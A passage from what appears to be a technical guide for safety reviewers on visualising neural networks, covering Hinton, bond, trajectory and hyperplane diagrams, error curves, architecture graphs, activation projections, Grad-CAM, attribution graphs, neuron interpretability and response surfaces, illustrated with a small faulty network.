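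The second task was to recognise symmetric patterns. In the simple version, every pattern was either symmetric about its centre, like 110011, or had opposite values in every mirrored pair of inputs, like 110100. Any one pair is enough to tell the two kinds apart, and the trained network relied on just one.

In the general version, a network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output had to distinguish symmetric patterns from all others. After training, the outer pair of inputs had the largest weights, and the remaining pairs had progressively smaller ones. The order of the pairs depended on the random starting weights.

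The symmetry task requires these uneven weights, though a reviewer might take them for a sign of poor training. Suppose the weights into a hidden unit are 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4. Every symmetric pattern adds up to 0 because the two weights in each pair cancel. The pattern 100010, which is not symmetric, adds up to 4 − 2 = 2. If all six weights had been 4 or −4, it would have added up to 0, just as a symmetric pattern does. Equal triangles, which are correct for the majority task, would therefore be an error here.

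A bond diagram contains no activations, so it cannot show what the network does with a particular input. Tzeng and Ma coloured the units according to one chosen input and made each connection as wide as its importance for that input. Their network classified points in a brain scan, and they drew it for two of those points without changing the weights. For a point outside the brain, the drawing showed that the network relied mainly on the point's position and brightness. For a point inside the brain, it relied on almost everything except the gradient, which is how fast the brightness changes nearby.

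Tzeng and Ma also warn that a large weight can mislead, because a small weight in the next layer may cancel its effect. They therefore multiply the weights along each path from input to output and, for a set of inputs, use the sizes of these products to score each input's importance. Before any adjustment for the data, the formula gives a and b half of the importance each in the sound nine-number network. Because it ignores the biases, it gives the same scores for the faulty network, where both inputs have negligible influence.

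### Trajectory diagrams

Wejchert and Tesauro also wanted to watch the weights change. A unit with six incoming weights is a point in six-dimensional space, and training moves that point around. Their trajectory diagram squeezes the movement into two dimensions. Each weight gets a spoke at a fixed angle θ, and the diagram adds up the weights as arrows along their spokes:

x = sum of (weight × cos θ)

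y = sum of (weight × sin θ)

The software repeatedly plots the point (x, y) during training, leaving a trail of dots, each coloured by the network's error when the dot was plotted.

In the symmetry experiment, each of the two hidden units had its own trajectory window. When the network reached a correct solution, the two trajectories either matched or moved in opposite directions. When it did not, one unit usually followed a normal path while the other veered onto a completely different one early in training. The weights into that second unit had the wrong signs, and training could not correct them.

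The animations also showed that the early stage mattered most, because it set the signs of the weights into the hidden units. Later training adjusted only their relative sizes. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting the weights in the right directions, but reported no test of this. A reviewer therefore has reason to ask for records from the first rounds of training. Bayeswatch's *GINN*, a later interactive tool with a slider for moving through training, stores more snapshots from the early stage.

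The trails leave out the thresholds. Two hidden units with the same weights can detect symmetry only if their thresholds differ, because otherwise they would act as a single unit. The nine-number network shows that this omission can hide a fault. Each of its hidden units has two incoming weights, so with the spokes at right angles the diagram is an ordinary graph that shows both weights exactly. The points for h1 and h2 are at (20, 20) and (−20, −20), opposite each other as in a good symmetry run, and they are in the same places in the sound network and the faulty one. An engineer could add a spoke for the bias, but each unit would then have three numbers to plot in two dimensions.

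With more than two weights, different sets of weights can land on the same point. For example, if six spokes are 60 degrees apart, the first and fourth point in opposite directions, so adding 1 to both of their weights does not move the point. The weights 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −4 therefore land on the same point as 5, 2, 1, 0, −2, −4. The first set gives a weighted sum of 0 for every symmetric pattern. The second gives 2 for the symmetric pattern with all six inputs on, so a unit with those weights may respond to it by mistake. Because the two sets have the same position, only the colour, which shows the error, might reveal the difference.

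Wejchert and Tesauro acknowledged this ambiguity and used the diagram to compare runs and notice deviations. This is reasonable as long as the spokes stay in the same order. Different trails then prove that the weights differed, although the weights may also have differed when the trails are identical.

They list finding errors in their code among the benefits of the graphics. This would be the most relevant finding for a reviewer, but they mention it in one phrase and describe none of the errors. It also comes from two people looking at networks they had built themselves.

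On their workstation, the display kept up with training only for networks of up to about 30 weights. The symmetry network has 14 weights and three thresholds. Larger networks needed a more powerful graphics computer. Current hardware can handle more weights, but in a bond diagram of several hundred, the triangles would still overlap too much to read easily.

### Hyperplane diagrams

A hyperplane diagram shows where in the space of possible inputs each hidden unit switches. With two inputs, that space is a flat square and the switching points form a straight line. The line is where the total going into the unit equals 0 and its activation is 0.5. For the sound nine-number network:

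h1 switches where 20a + 20b − 10 = 0, or a + b = 0.5

h2 switches where −20a − 20b + 30 = 0, or a + b = 1.5

The drawing has a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical one, with the four possible inputs at the corners of a square. The two lines are diagonal and parallel. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the output should be 1, lie between them. The corner (0, 0) is below both lines and (1, 1) is above them.

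In the faulty network, h2 switches where −20a − 20b + 10 = 0, which is the line a + b = 0.5, the same line as for h1. The picture therefore shows one line instead of two, and (1, 1) is now on the same side of it as (0, 1) and (1, 0). A reviewer can see that something is wrong without doing any algebra. Swapping the two hidden units, which is harmless, does not move the lines.

The diagram also helps with validation. When the two worn sensors each read 0.7, the input is the point (0.7, 0.7), where a + b = 1.4. This point lies between the two lines, just short of the second, so a reviewer can see that the network will give the wrong answer and by how small a margin.

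However, the diagram does not show how sharply a unit switches, because a line has no thickness. If the weights and biases of both hidden units in the sound network were ten times smaller, both lines would stay in place, but h1 and h2 would each be only 0.73 at the corner (0, 1), and the output there would fall from nearly 1 to 0.32. The diagram also does not show the output unit's weights and bias. Changing the output bias from −30 to −10 makes the output 1 at all four corners without moving either line. With three inputs, each line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, which nobody can draw directly.

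Lorien Pratt, a computer scientist at the Colorado School of Mines, animated these lines to find out why networks sometimes learn badly when engineers start them from the weights of an older network. *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks* (1992) describes an example in which the new task was the same as the old one except that the data had shifted along one axis. Some of the old lines were still useful and others had to move. In the animation, one line with large weights seemed fixed in place, and the network took about 3,100 passes through the training data to learn the task, compared with about 600 for a network with random starting weights.

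Such a line stays nearly still for two reasons. First, each training step contains the factor y(1 − y), where y is the unit's activation. This factor is 0.25 when y is 0.5, but only 0.00005 when the total input to the unit is 10. The same factor kept the faulty nine-number network from recovering. Second, a unit with one input switches where the input equals −bias/weight, so a training step that changes the bias by 0.1 moves the switching point by 0.1 when the weight is 1, but by only 0.005 when the weight is 20.

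Shrinking all the old weights would free the stuck lines, but Pratt had also observed that lines in useful positions drift away unless their weights are large. Pratt's method therefore measures how well each old line separates the new data, then gives large weights to the useful lines and small ones to the rest. The network in the example needed 390 passes with this method. Pratt then tested it on seven tasks, including vowel recognition and heart disease diagnosis, with 100 training runs for each method on each task. The rescaled networks learned faster than random ones on six tasks and equally fast on the seventh, and reached the same final accuracy.

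A line that stays still can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on whether it separates the data. Whether it does is worth checking whenever developers have retrained an existing network for a new aircraft or sensor.

Pratt and Nicodemus (1994), in *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator*, described how such animations led to new algorithms for reusing old weights, removing unneeded units, and training with positive examples only. They considered pictures of two-input networks a good source of hypotheses, which researchers can later evaluate on problems with more inputs. Pratt had already worked this way, and the approach also suits reviewers. The stuck line was visible in one small example, but the evidence for the remedy came from 1,400 training runs.

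### TensorFlow Playground

TensorFlow Playground is a web page from Google on which anyone can build and train a small network without writing code. Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, describe what a user can change:

- the task (sorting points into classes or predicting a number), one of four artificial data sets, and the amount of noise in the data
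- the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the activation function
- the inputs, which can include products and squares of the two basic ones
- the step size, the number of examples per step, and a penalty on large weights

During training, the user can watch the curves between units change width and colour with the weights, while a graph in the corner plots the error. The most useful addition is a small square heatmap inside each unit, coloured by the unit's activation at every combination of the two inputs. The heatmap includes the information in the hyperplane diagram, because the colour changes at the switching line, and it also shows how sharp the change is.

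If the faulty nine-number network were drawn this way, the heatmap for h2 would be the negative of the one for h1, as in the Hinton diagram. The output's heatmap would be a flat colour, whereas the sound network's has a diagonal band. A novice could see that the output no longer depends on the inputs.

Smilkov and colleagues give two examples that would be useful for training reviewers. In one network, several units in the first hidden layer have already learned to classify the data, so the later layers are redundant. In the other, the user has set the step size to its maximum and training has failed completely, leaving thick connections and heatmaps with harsh contrasts. In other failed runs, the weights shrink towards zero and the heatmaps do not become more complex from layer to layer. The page's address records the current settings, so an instructor can save a sound or faulty configuration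 as a link and add it to a set of reference pictures.

People who already know about neural networks like Playground. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) had 31 graduate students, all of whom had studied neural networks, try seven visualisation tools for five to seven minutes each. Playground scored 77.82 out of 100 for usability, not significantly less than the 80.97 for their own tool, and more students named it the most effective than any other. Netron, which draws a network's layout but not its training, scored lowest at 59.76. The students rated how clear and trustworthy the tools seemed, but did not have to find a fault.

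Beginners had a harder time. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine first-time users who were observed working with Playground and a tool for exploring data. In Playground, some users did not know terms such as "sigmoid activation", and one could not find the button that starts training. Some wondered why the error curve was smooth in one run and jagged in the next. When a network failed to learn, they did not know whether to add layers or change something else. A reviewer who is new to neural networks is probably more like these users than like the graduate students, so Playground is likely to work better with an instructor or a written exercise than alone.

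It is also only a teaching tool. It trains its own small networks on its own data, so a reviewer cannot load the network under review into it.

### Error curves

An error curve plots the network's error against the round of training. It takes up the same space whether the network has nine weights or nine million, which is one reason engineers draw it for almost every network. They usually put two curves on the same axes, one for the training set and one for a validation set, which is data held back from training. The name can confuse reviewers, because a validation set helps to check whether the network copes with unfamiliar examples, but not whether the system does what its users need.

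In a healthy run, both curves fall quickly, then slowly, and level off close together at an acceptable error. If the validation curve falls at first and then rises while the training curve keeps falling, the network is overfitting, which means it is learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Google's machine-learning course treats this divergence as the standard sign of overfitting. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* reports that performance on held-out data eventually peaked for every model in one of its chapters, so a rise in validation error alone is no reason to reject a network. The reviewer should ask which round's weights the developers kept. If they chose the round with the lowest validation error, that figure slightly understates the network's error on new data, and the error should be measured again on a third set of data.

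Curves that level off too high mean the network has not learned the task. The faulty nine-number network would give a flat line at 0.5, but the curve would not show which unit causes the fault.

Jagged curves are harder to interpret. For an oscillating curve, Google recommends removing bad examples from the data, reducing the step size, or starting again with a few trustworthy examples. But Wejchert and Tesauro saw spikes in their successful runs because they presented the patterns in random order.

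Because the error is an average, a low curve can also hide failures on rare cases. Only eight of the 64 patterns in the general symmetry task are symmetric, so a network that outputs "not symmetric" every time has a mean squared error of 0.125. Wejchert and Tesauro showed the state of the output unit in a second window below the error. In a good run, the output wavered at first and then split into two bands, one for each answer. A network whose output was always the same would produce only one band.

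Mistakes in the training program can also distort the curve itself. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 bugs from programs written with PyTorch, a common library for neural networks. Thirteen of them stopped the program with an error message and six turned out to be questions, which left nine silent bugs. Three of these would affect the curves in different ways:

- One program never reset its running total of the error. If the true errors in three rounds are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, such a total reads 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and a network that is improving appears to get worse.
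- Another shuffled the inputs and the wanted outputs separately, so that each input came with a random answer. The best a network can then do is to output the average answer every time. For a task where half the answers are 1 and half are 0, the curve would fall to 0.25 and stay there, as if the network were too small.
- A third calculated accuracy on lists of mismatched shapes, which can make the program compare every output with every wanted output. With 100 examples, that is 10,000 comparisons in place of 100. If half the answers are 1, the result is 50% however good the network is.

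In a second collection, of 18 silent training errors, *torchtest2* found 15 that a check of the network alone could not detect. Both collections are small, but in both, most silent bugs were in the code around the network. Expert teams make such mistakes too. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs in two software packages for training very large networks and then discovered three more, all of which NVIDIA confirmed.

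A reviewer can guard against some of these bugs by having someone else recompute the last point on the curve. That person would load the saved weights, run the original training examples through the network and calculate the error with a separate program. If the total was never reset or the accuracy was miscounted, the two results will disagree. If the answers were shuffled separately from the inputs, the results would still agree, because the network did end up with an error of 0.25. A plot of outputs against wanted outputs would reveal that bug, because all the outputs would lie near the average.

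## Two-dimensional views of networks too large to draw whole

Hinton diagrams and bond diagrams, unlike error curves, grow with every weight, so they soon become too large for a screen. A layer that connects 4,096 units to another 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights, while a 4K monitor has 8,294,400 pixels. Even at one pixel per weight, about half the layer would not fit, and a large network has dozens of such layers. With gghinton's limit of about 50 by 50 squares, the layer would need more than 6,700 Hinton diagrams.

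Shrinking the picture can hide strong connections. If the engineer scales the grid to the height of the monitor, each pixel represents about 3.6 weights, and software usually averages them. Weights of 20 and −20 average to 0, so two strong connections would look like no connection.

Engineers therefore have to leave nearly everything out. They can draw the layers and omit the weights, plot each input's activations as a single point, mark the regions of one input that affected the output, or trace the few internal steps that mattered most for one answer. A reviewer needs to know what each view leaves out.

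### Architecture graphs

An architecture graph has a box for each layer and arrows for the data that flows between layers. To draw one, a program reads the saved network, lists its operations and connections, merges the operations that belong to the same layer, and folds repeated groups of layers into blocks. It then labels each box with the layer's type, the size of its output and its number of weights.

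In *A New Visual Notation For The Design Of Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from Lugano, Kasperski (2026) used ten existing tools to draw the same small network, which sorts images into ten classes. The network has two convolutional layers, each of which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. After each convolutional layer, a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 square.

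| Layer | Output size | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 28 × 28 | 0 |
| Convolution, 32 filters of 3 × 3 | 26 × 26 × 32 | 320 |
| Pooling, 2 × 2 | 13 × 13 × 32 | 0 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 11 × 11 × 64 | 18,496 |
| Pooling, 2 × 2 | 5 × 5 × 64 | 0 |
| Flattening into one list | 1,600 | 0 |
| Fully connected layer | 128 | 204,928 |
| Output | 10 | 1,290 |

A reviewer can compare this layout with the design and also use it to count parameters. The fully connected layer has (1,600 + 1) × 128 = 204,928 weights and biases, which is 91% of the network's total, so any concern about too little training data applies mostly to this layer.

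The sizes also show that the last pooling layer ignores the final row and column of its input, because the grid is 11 cells wide and 2 × 2 squares cover only ten of them. Tracing this back through the earlier layers shows that the bottom two rows and the rightmost two columns of the image cannot affect the output. This is harmless if the network classifies centred handwritten digits, but it would matter if the network had to detect another aircraft as it entered the picture from the right.

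In Kasperski's comparison, only six of the ten tools display these sizes. Most also use similar boxes for different kinds of layer, so a reader has to read the text labels one by one. Kasperski proposes a separate symbol for each kind, such as a small square inside a larger one for a convolutional layer, with the inner square growing as the filter does. A user can also group layers into a block with a dashed border and collapse it into a single box. This helps with a network such as ResNet-101, whose 101 layers are too many to take in at once. Kasperski credits only one existing tool, Moniel, with grouping layers, but TensorBoard seems to deserve credit too, because its graph view can collapse operations that the programmer has named as a group.

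DeepSketch, the program that implements Kasperski's notation, is for designing networks by hand, so its drawings show what somebody intended to build. Tools such as Netron draw the graph from the saved network. A reviewer needs both drawings to verify the network, because an error would show up as a difference between them.

An architecture graph omits the value of every weight, so the sound and faulty nine-number networks have identical graphs. Folding can also hide structural errors. If one of 24 supposedly identical blocks has the wrong filter size, a program that folds blocks based on their names will hide the error. The program should check that blocks match before folding them.

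NeuralVis, a tool for software engineers that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2019, adds activations to the layer diagram. An engineer can feed in two inputs and compare the outputs of the intermediate layers. If the network gives different answers for an image and a slightly altered copy, the engineer can see where in the network their outputs begin to diverge. Comparing thousands of inputs requires a more compact visualisation.

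### Projections of activations

When a layer has 1,000 units, each input produces a list of 1,000 activations, which is a point in 1,000-dimensional space. A projection plots these points in two dimensions, one for each input. The reviewer can use it to look for groups of inputs that the network treats differently from the rest, perhaps ones that the requirements do not mention.

Principal component analysis is the simplest method. Call the list of activations for one input a and the average of all the lists m. The program computes a covariance matrix C, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together, and finds the directions v in which the points spread out most:

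C = average of (a − m)(a − m)ᵀ

C v = λ v

Each λ is the variance along its direction. The program takes the two directions with the largest values and plots every input at

x = v1 · (a − m)

y = v2 · (a − m)

The fraction of the variance that the picture keeps is (λ1 + λ2) divided by the sum of all the λ values. A reviewer should ask for this number, because a picture that keeps 95% of the variance is more trustworthy than one that keeps 20%.

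The nine-number network is an example of what the method can find. For the four possible inputs, the sound network's hidden activations are, after rounding, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their variance is 0.25 in the direction of h1 − h2 and 0.125 in the direction of h1 + h2. In the faulty network, the variances in these directions are 0.375 and 0. The zero means that h1 + h2 never changes, which is the fault.

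In a layer with 200 units, however, the picture would omit this clue, because it shows the two directions with the most variance and the clue is a direction with none. A similar problem arises with the sound network, whose output depends only on h1 + h2. This is the component with the smaller variance, so keeping only the first component would discard the quantity that determines the output. Principal component analysis keeps the directions that vary most, which the later layers may hardly use.

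Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, mainly keep neighbouring points together. t-SNE converts the distance between each pair of points into a similarity that falls quickly as the distance grows. It then places the points on the page at random and moves them step by step until their similarities on the page match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points on the page to preserve those links. Both methods tend to produce clear clusters, but the axes have no meaning, and neither the size of a cluster nor the gap between two clusters is a reliable measurement.

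In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues tested how much t-SNE pictures could reveal about image classifiers. They plotted 2,000 images at a time as points coloured by class, and measured the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the picture that belong to its own class. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). Some of the networks were convolutional and the others were plain networks with four fully connected hidden layers.

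| Test images and what the picture shows | Neighbourhood hit | Accuracy on full test set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| MNIST, last hidden layer of plain network, untrained | 83.78% | – |
| MNIST, same layer after training | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer of plain network, untrained | 20.94% | – |
| SVHN, same layer after training | 67.00% | 77.38% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer of convolutional network, trained | 85.02% | 93.76% |
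| CIFAR-10, last hidden layer of convolutional network, trained | 53.43% | 79.19% |

The untrained MNIST network had random weights, yet its picture showed fairly tidy clusters, because handwritten digits are easy to tell apart even as raw pixels. Tidy clusters are therefore evidence that a network has learned something only if the reviewer also sees the picture from before training. Conversely, poorly separated classes do not necessarily mean that a network classifies badly. In the CIFAR-10 result, nearly half of a typical point's neighbours belonged to other classes, but the network still classified 79% of the images correctly.

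The best evidence that these pictures are useful came from the house numbers, where a pattern in a picture led to a prediction that a separate measurement confirmed. Each digit formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images behind the points and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They suspected that the networks were needlessly learning this difference, so they reduced every image to its edges and trained again. The plain network then classified 1,030 more test images correctly, a gain of 3.96 percentage points, while the convolutional network improved by only 0.65 points.

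They also used a picture to check the data. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the 2,000 training images in it, and one of those was mislabelled. A reviewer who knows little about networks could look for such errors by clicking on points that sit among points of other colours.

Comparing two versions of a network is harder because, as Rauber and colleagues note, t-SNE can move whole clusters after a small change in the data. A retrained network may therefore look very different even when little has changed. When they compared layers, they started every projection from the same arrangement of points, and it would be sensible to request this for any before-and-after pair.

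Their other kind of picture has a point for each hidden unit. It places two units close together if their activations rise and fall together, or if one rises as the other falls:

dissimilarity = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the two units' activations over a set of inputs. In the sound nine-number network, r is −1/3 and the dissimilarity is 0.67. In the faulty one, r is −1 and the dissimilarity is 0, so h1 and h2 are plotted at the same point. Swapping the two hidden units, which disrupted the comparison of weight lists, changes neither r nor the dissimilarity.

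The map compares units in pairs, so it could miss a cancellation spread over dozens of them, and overlapping units may just be redundant. In a digit classifier, Rauber and colleagues found that the units most useful for recognising an 8 were scattered across the map before training and grouped in one part of it afterwards.

### Heat maps over an input

The saliency maps that EASA mentions are heat maps laid over an input. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is a widely used method for convolutional networks. It works on feature maps, the grids of responses that a convolutional layer produces, one for each filter.

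An engineer runs an image through the network, chooses a class, and usually takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. The program works out how much the score y for that class would change if each cell of each map rose slightly. It averages these values over the Z cells of map k to get a single weight for the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × sum over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ

It then adds up the maps with these weights and replaces any negative result with 0:

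heat in a cell = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Finally, it stretches the grid over the image and colours it.

Suppose a network decides whether a camera image contains a runway. Its last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, with α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.25.

| Part of image | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
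| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map has one bright corner, and the other three are blank for different reasons: neither filter responded at the top right, the evidence at the bottom left counted against a runway, and the evidence for and against a runway cancelled out at the bottom right. A reviewer who wants to know why the network nearly missed the runway would care most about the bottom left, so they should also ask for a map of the evidence against the class. The program can make one by reversing the signs of the weights.

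Grad-CAM also loses detail, partly because its grid is coarse. If the last maps have 14 × 14 cells and the image has 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers a 16 × 16 pixel square. The averaging step can also make a whole map disappear if raising half of its cells would increase the score and raising the other half would reduce it equally.

The method can still expose a network that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, using image search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It scored 82% on a balanced test set, but its heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training data, a new network scored 90%, and in their examples its heat maps highlighted clothing and stethoscopes.

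Overall accuracy on similarly skewed data would have hidden this validation problem. A reviewer has good reason to investigate heat in the wrong place, but can infer much less from heat in the right place. As Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

### Attribution graphs

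Unlike a heat map, which covers only the input, an attribution graph also includes the steps between input and output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic for language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's layers of hidden units compute, then draw this network's units, called features, instead of the model's own. Training allows only a few features to be active at a time, in the hope that each will be easier to interpret. The largest of these second networks had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

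They then run one prompt and record the active features. The features never reproduce the original exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which supply whatever is missing. An arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

This is the same product as in an ordinary unit, and the arrows into a feature add up to the total that determines its activation. To make the sums this simple, Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model takes information from.

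The graph for the prompt "36+59=" has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, while features for "about 30" and "about 59" narrow down the range of the sum. Together, the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has a different last digit but is still roughly the right size.

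A reviewer could use such a graph to examine whether an answer came from the right information, but the graph explains only part of the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's hidden layers with features and added no error corrections, the most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. These cases were harder than average because they excluded tokens that the model predicted with more than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but part of the explanation then consists of error nodes that nobody can interpret. For one sample prompt, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80, meaning that features and input tokens supplied about 80% of the inputs to the nodes, weighted by importance. It scored 0.61 on a stricter measure that counts only influence running all the way from the input tokens to the answer.

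The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program has to prune it. The program ignores the signs of the arrows' values and scales the values entering each node to add up to 1. If an output receives 6 from feature P and −2 from feature Q, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If half of P's input comes from feature R, then R's influence on the output through P is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The program adds up each node's influence over all routes, then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total. It prunes the arrows among them in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500.

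The threshold makes a large difference, as Ameisen and colleagues found for a prompt that asked for an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A 27-node graph is far easier to read than a 236-node one, but the smaller graph leaves out more than 40% of the input to its important nodes, so reviewers should see the completeness score beside the picture. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and researchers group similar features by hand before they can describe what happens in the network.

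Holding the attention fixed leaves a more serious gap. When asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text after "(B)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The graph also omits inactive features, even when their suppression determined the answer. Each graph describes only one prompt, so a reviewer would need many to judge the model over its operating envelope.

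The open-source package *circuit-tracer* computes and displays these graphs, and lets users change a feature to see how the output changes. It works only with models whose features have already been trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the features takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

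### Whether one unit stands for one concept

Training millions of extra features only makes sense if the model's own hidden units, usually called neurons, are hard to interpret. This was the common view when Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. If so, any label on a single neuron in a drawing would be partly wrong.

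Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata worked on the early studies of that image network and now thinks they misread the evidence. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Neurons that seem to detect a mixture of things often turn out to have developed from one idea. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

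These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the same company, Goodfire, provide a firmer test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They wrote descriptions of neurons in another language model and gave them to a separate AI model, which could then distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons that do mix concepts.

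Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its only effect on the output is to make the word "John" more likely.

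The older view and the newer findings therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A label in a drawing should make clear whether it describes what activates the unit or what the unit does to the output. Labelling this neuron "adds the word John" rather than "responds to the Gospels" would avoid misleading a reviewer.

The newer evidence makes it reasonable to draw a network's own neurons and expect most of the labels to mean something, but it is still not safe to rely on any single label. If 90% of neurons have one main function, a drawing of 55 neurons picked at random would contain about five or six that do not. The drawings would also still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9%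 in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

A network can also be wrong even when all its units are readable. In the faulty nine-number network, each unit stands for one clear concept (h1 is on when at least one input is on, and h2 is on when neither is), but the output is still useless.

### What a newcomer can read unaided

A reviewer who is new to neural networks can probably check an architecture graph without help if it has a key to the kinds of layer and a size on every arrow. The checks are counting, comparing the graph with a design and following sizes from box to box, and they resemble what reviewers already do on ordinary systems. It takes some practice to recognise what a size implies, such as the ignored edge of the image in Kasperski's example.

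Grad-CAM needs even less explanation, because the reviewer knows what a runway or a stethoscope looks like. This helps the reviewer spot a network that relies on the wrong thing, but it also makes Grad-CAM easy to trust too much. The reviewer should at least learn that a blank region may still have affected the network's answer.

An expert has to choose the layer, make the projection and explain that the axes have no meaning. A reviewer who knows the application may then be better suited to explore it. For example, someone who has spent years looking at runway images is well placed to notice that the points in a stray cluster are all photographs taken at dusk.

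Attribution graphs are still specialist tools. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes mislabelled features even in simple addition. One feature seemed, from the texts that activated it, to represent any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. A reviewer could check a single claim from such a graph by asking the engineers to suppress a feature and show how the answer changes, but should not have to find the claim in the graph without help.

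## Plotting a network in three dimensions

The remaining kind of picture in Craven and Shavlik's survey is the response-function plot, which shows a unit's output as height against two of its inputs. When the unit is a network output and the other inputs are fixed, the plot is a response surface. It suits newcomers because it shows how the output depends on the inputs, which is what the specification covers, and leaves out the weights and hidden units.

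### Response surfaces

To draw a response surface, an engineer picks two inputs, holds the others at stated values, and lays a grid over the ranges of the two. A program runs the network at every grid point, plots each output as a height, and joins neighbouring points into a surface. A cliff in the surface means a small change in an input changes the output sharply. A ridge is a narrow band of high output, and in a flat region neither input affects the output.

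The nine-number network has only two inputs, so one surface can show its output across the whole input range. With steps of 0.05, the grid has 21 × 21 = 441 points. The sound network gives a flat-topped ridge along the line a + b = 1 that falls to low corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The sides of the ridge are steep, with the output climbing from 0.0005 to 0.9995 as a + b goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The faulty network gives an exactly flat sheet at a height of about 0.00005. Both plots need a vertical axis from 0 to 1, because software that fits the axis to the data may magnify rounding errors in the flat sheet until they look like hills.

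The grid can also mislead. With steps of 0.5, the sound network's heights are all close to 0, 0.5 or 1, and joining them produces a shape like a pitched roof, with no cliffs. With only the four corners, the picture depends on how the software splits the square into triangles. Splitting it along the diagonal between the two high corners gives a ridge, and splitting it along the other diagonal gives a valley. Some software coarsens the picture by default. VizWiz, a browser program from 1997, drew most surfaces at half resolution to save time, according to *Techniques for Effective/Efficient Visualizations Over the Internet*. A simple check is to halve the step and draw the surface again. If a slope gets noticeably steeper, the first grid was too coarse.

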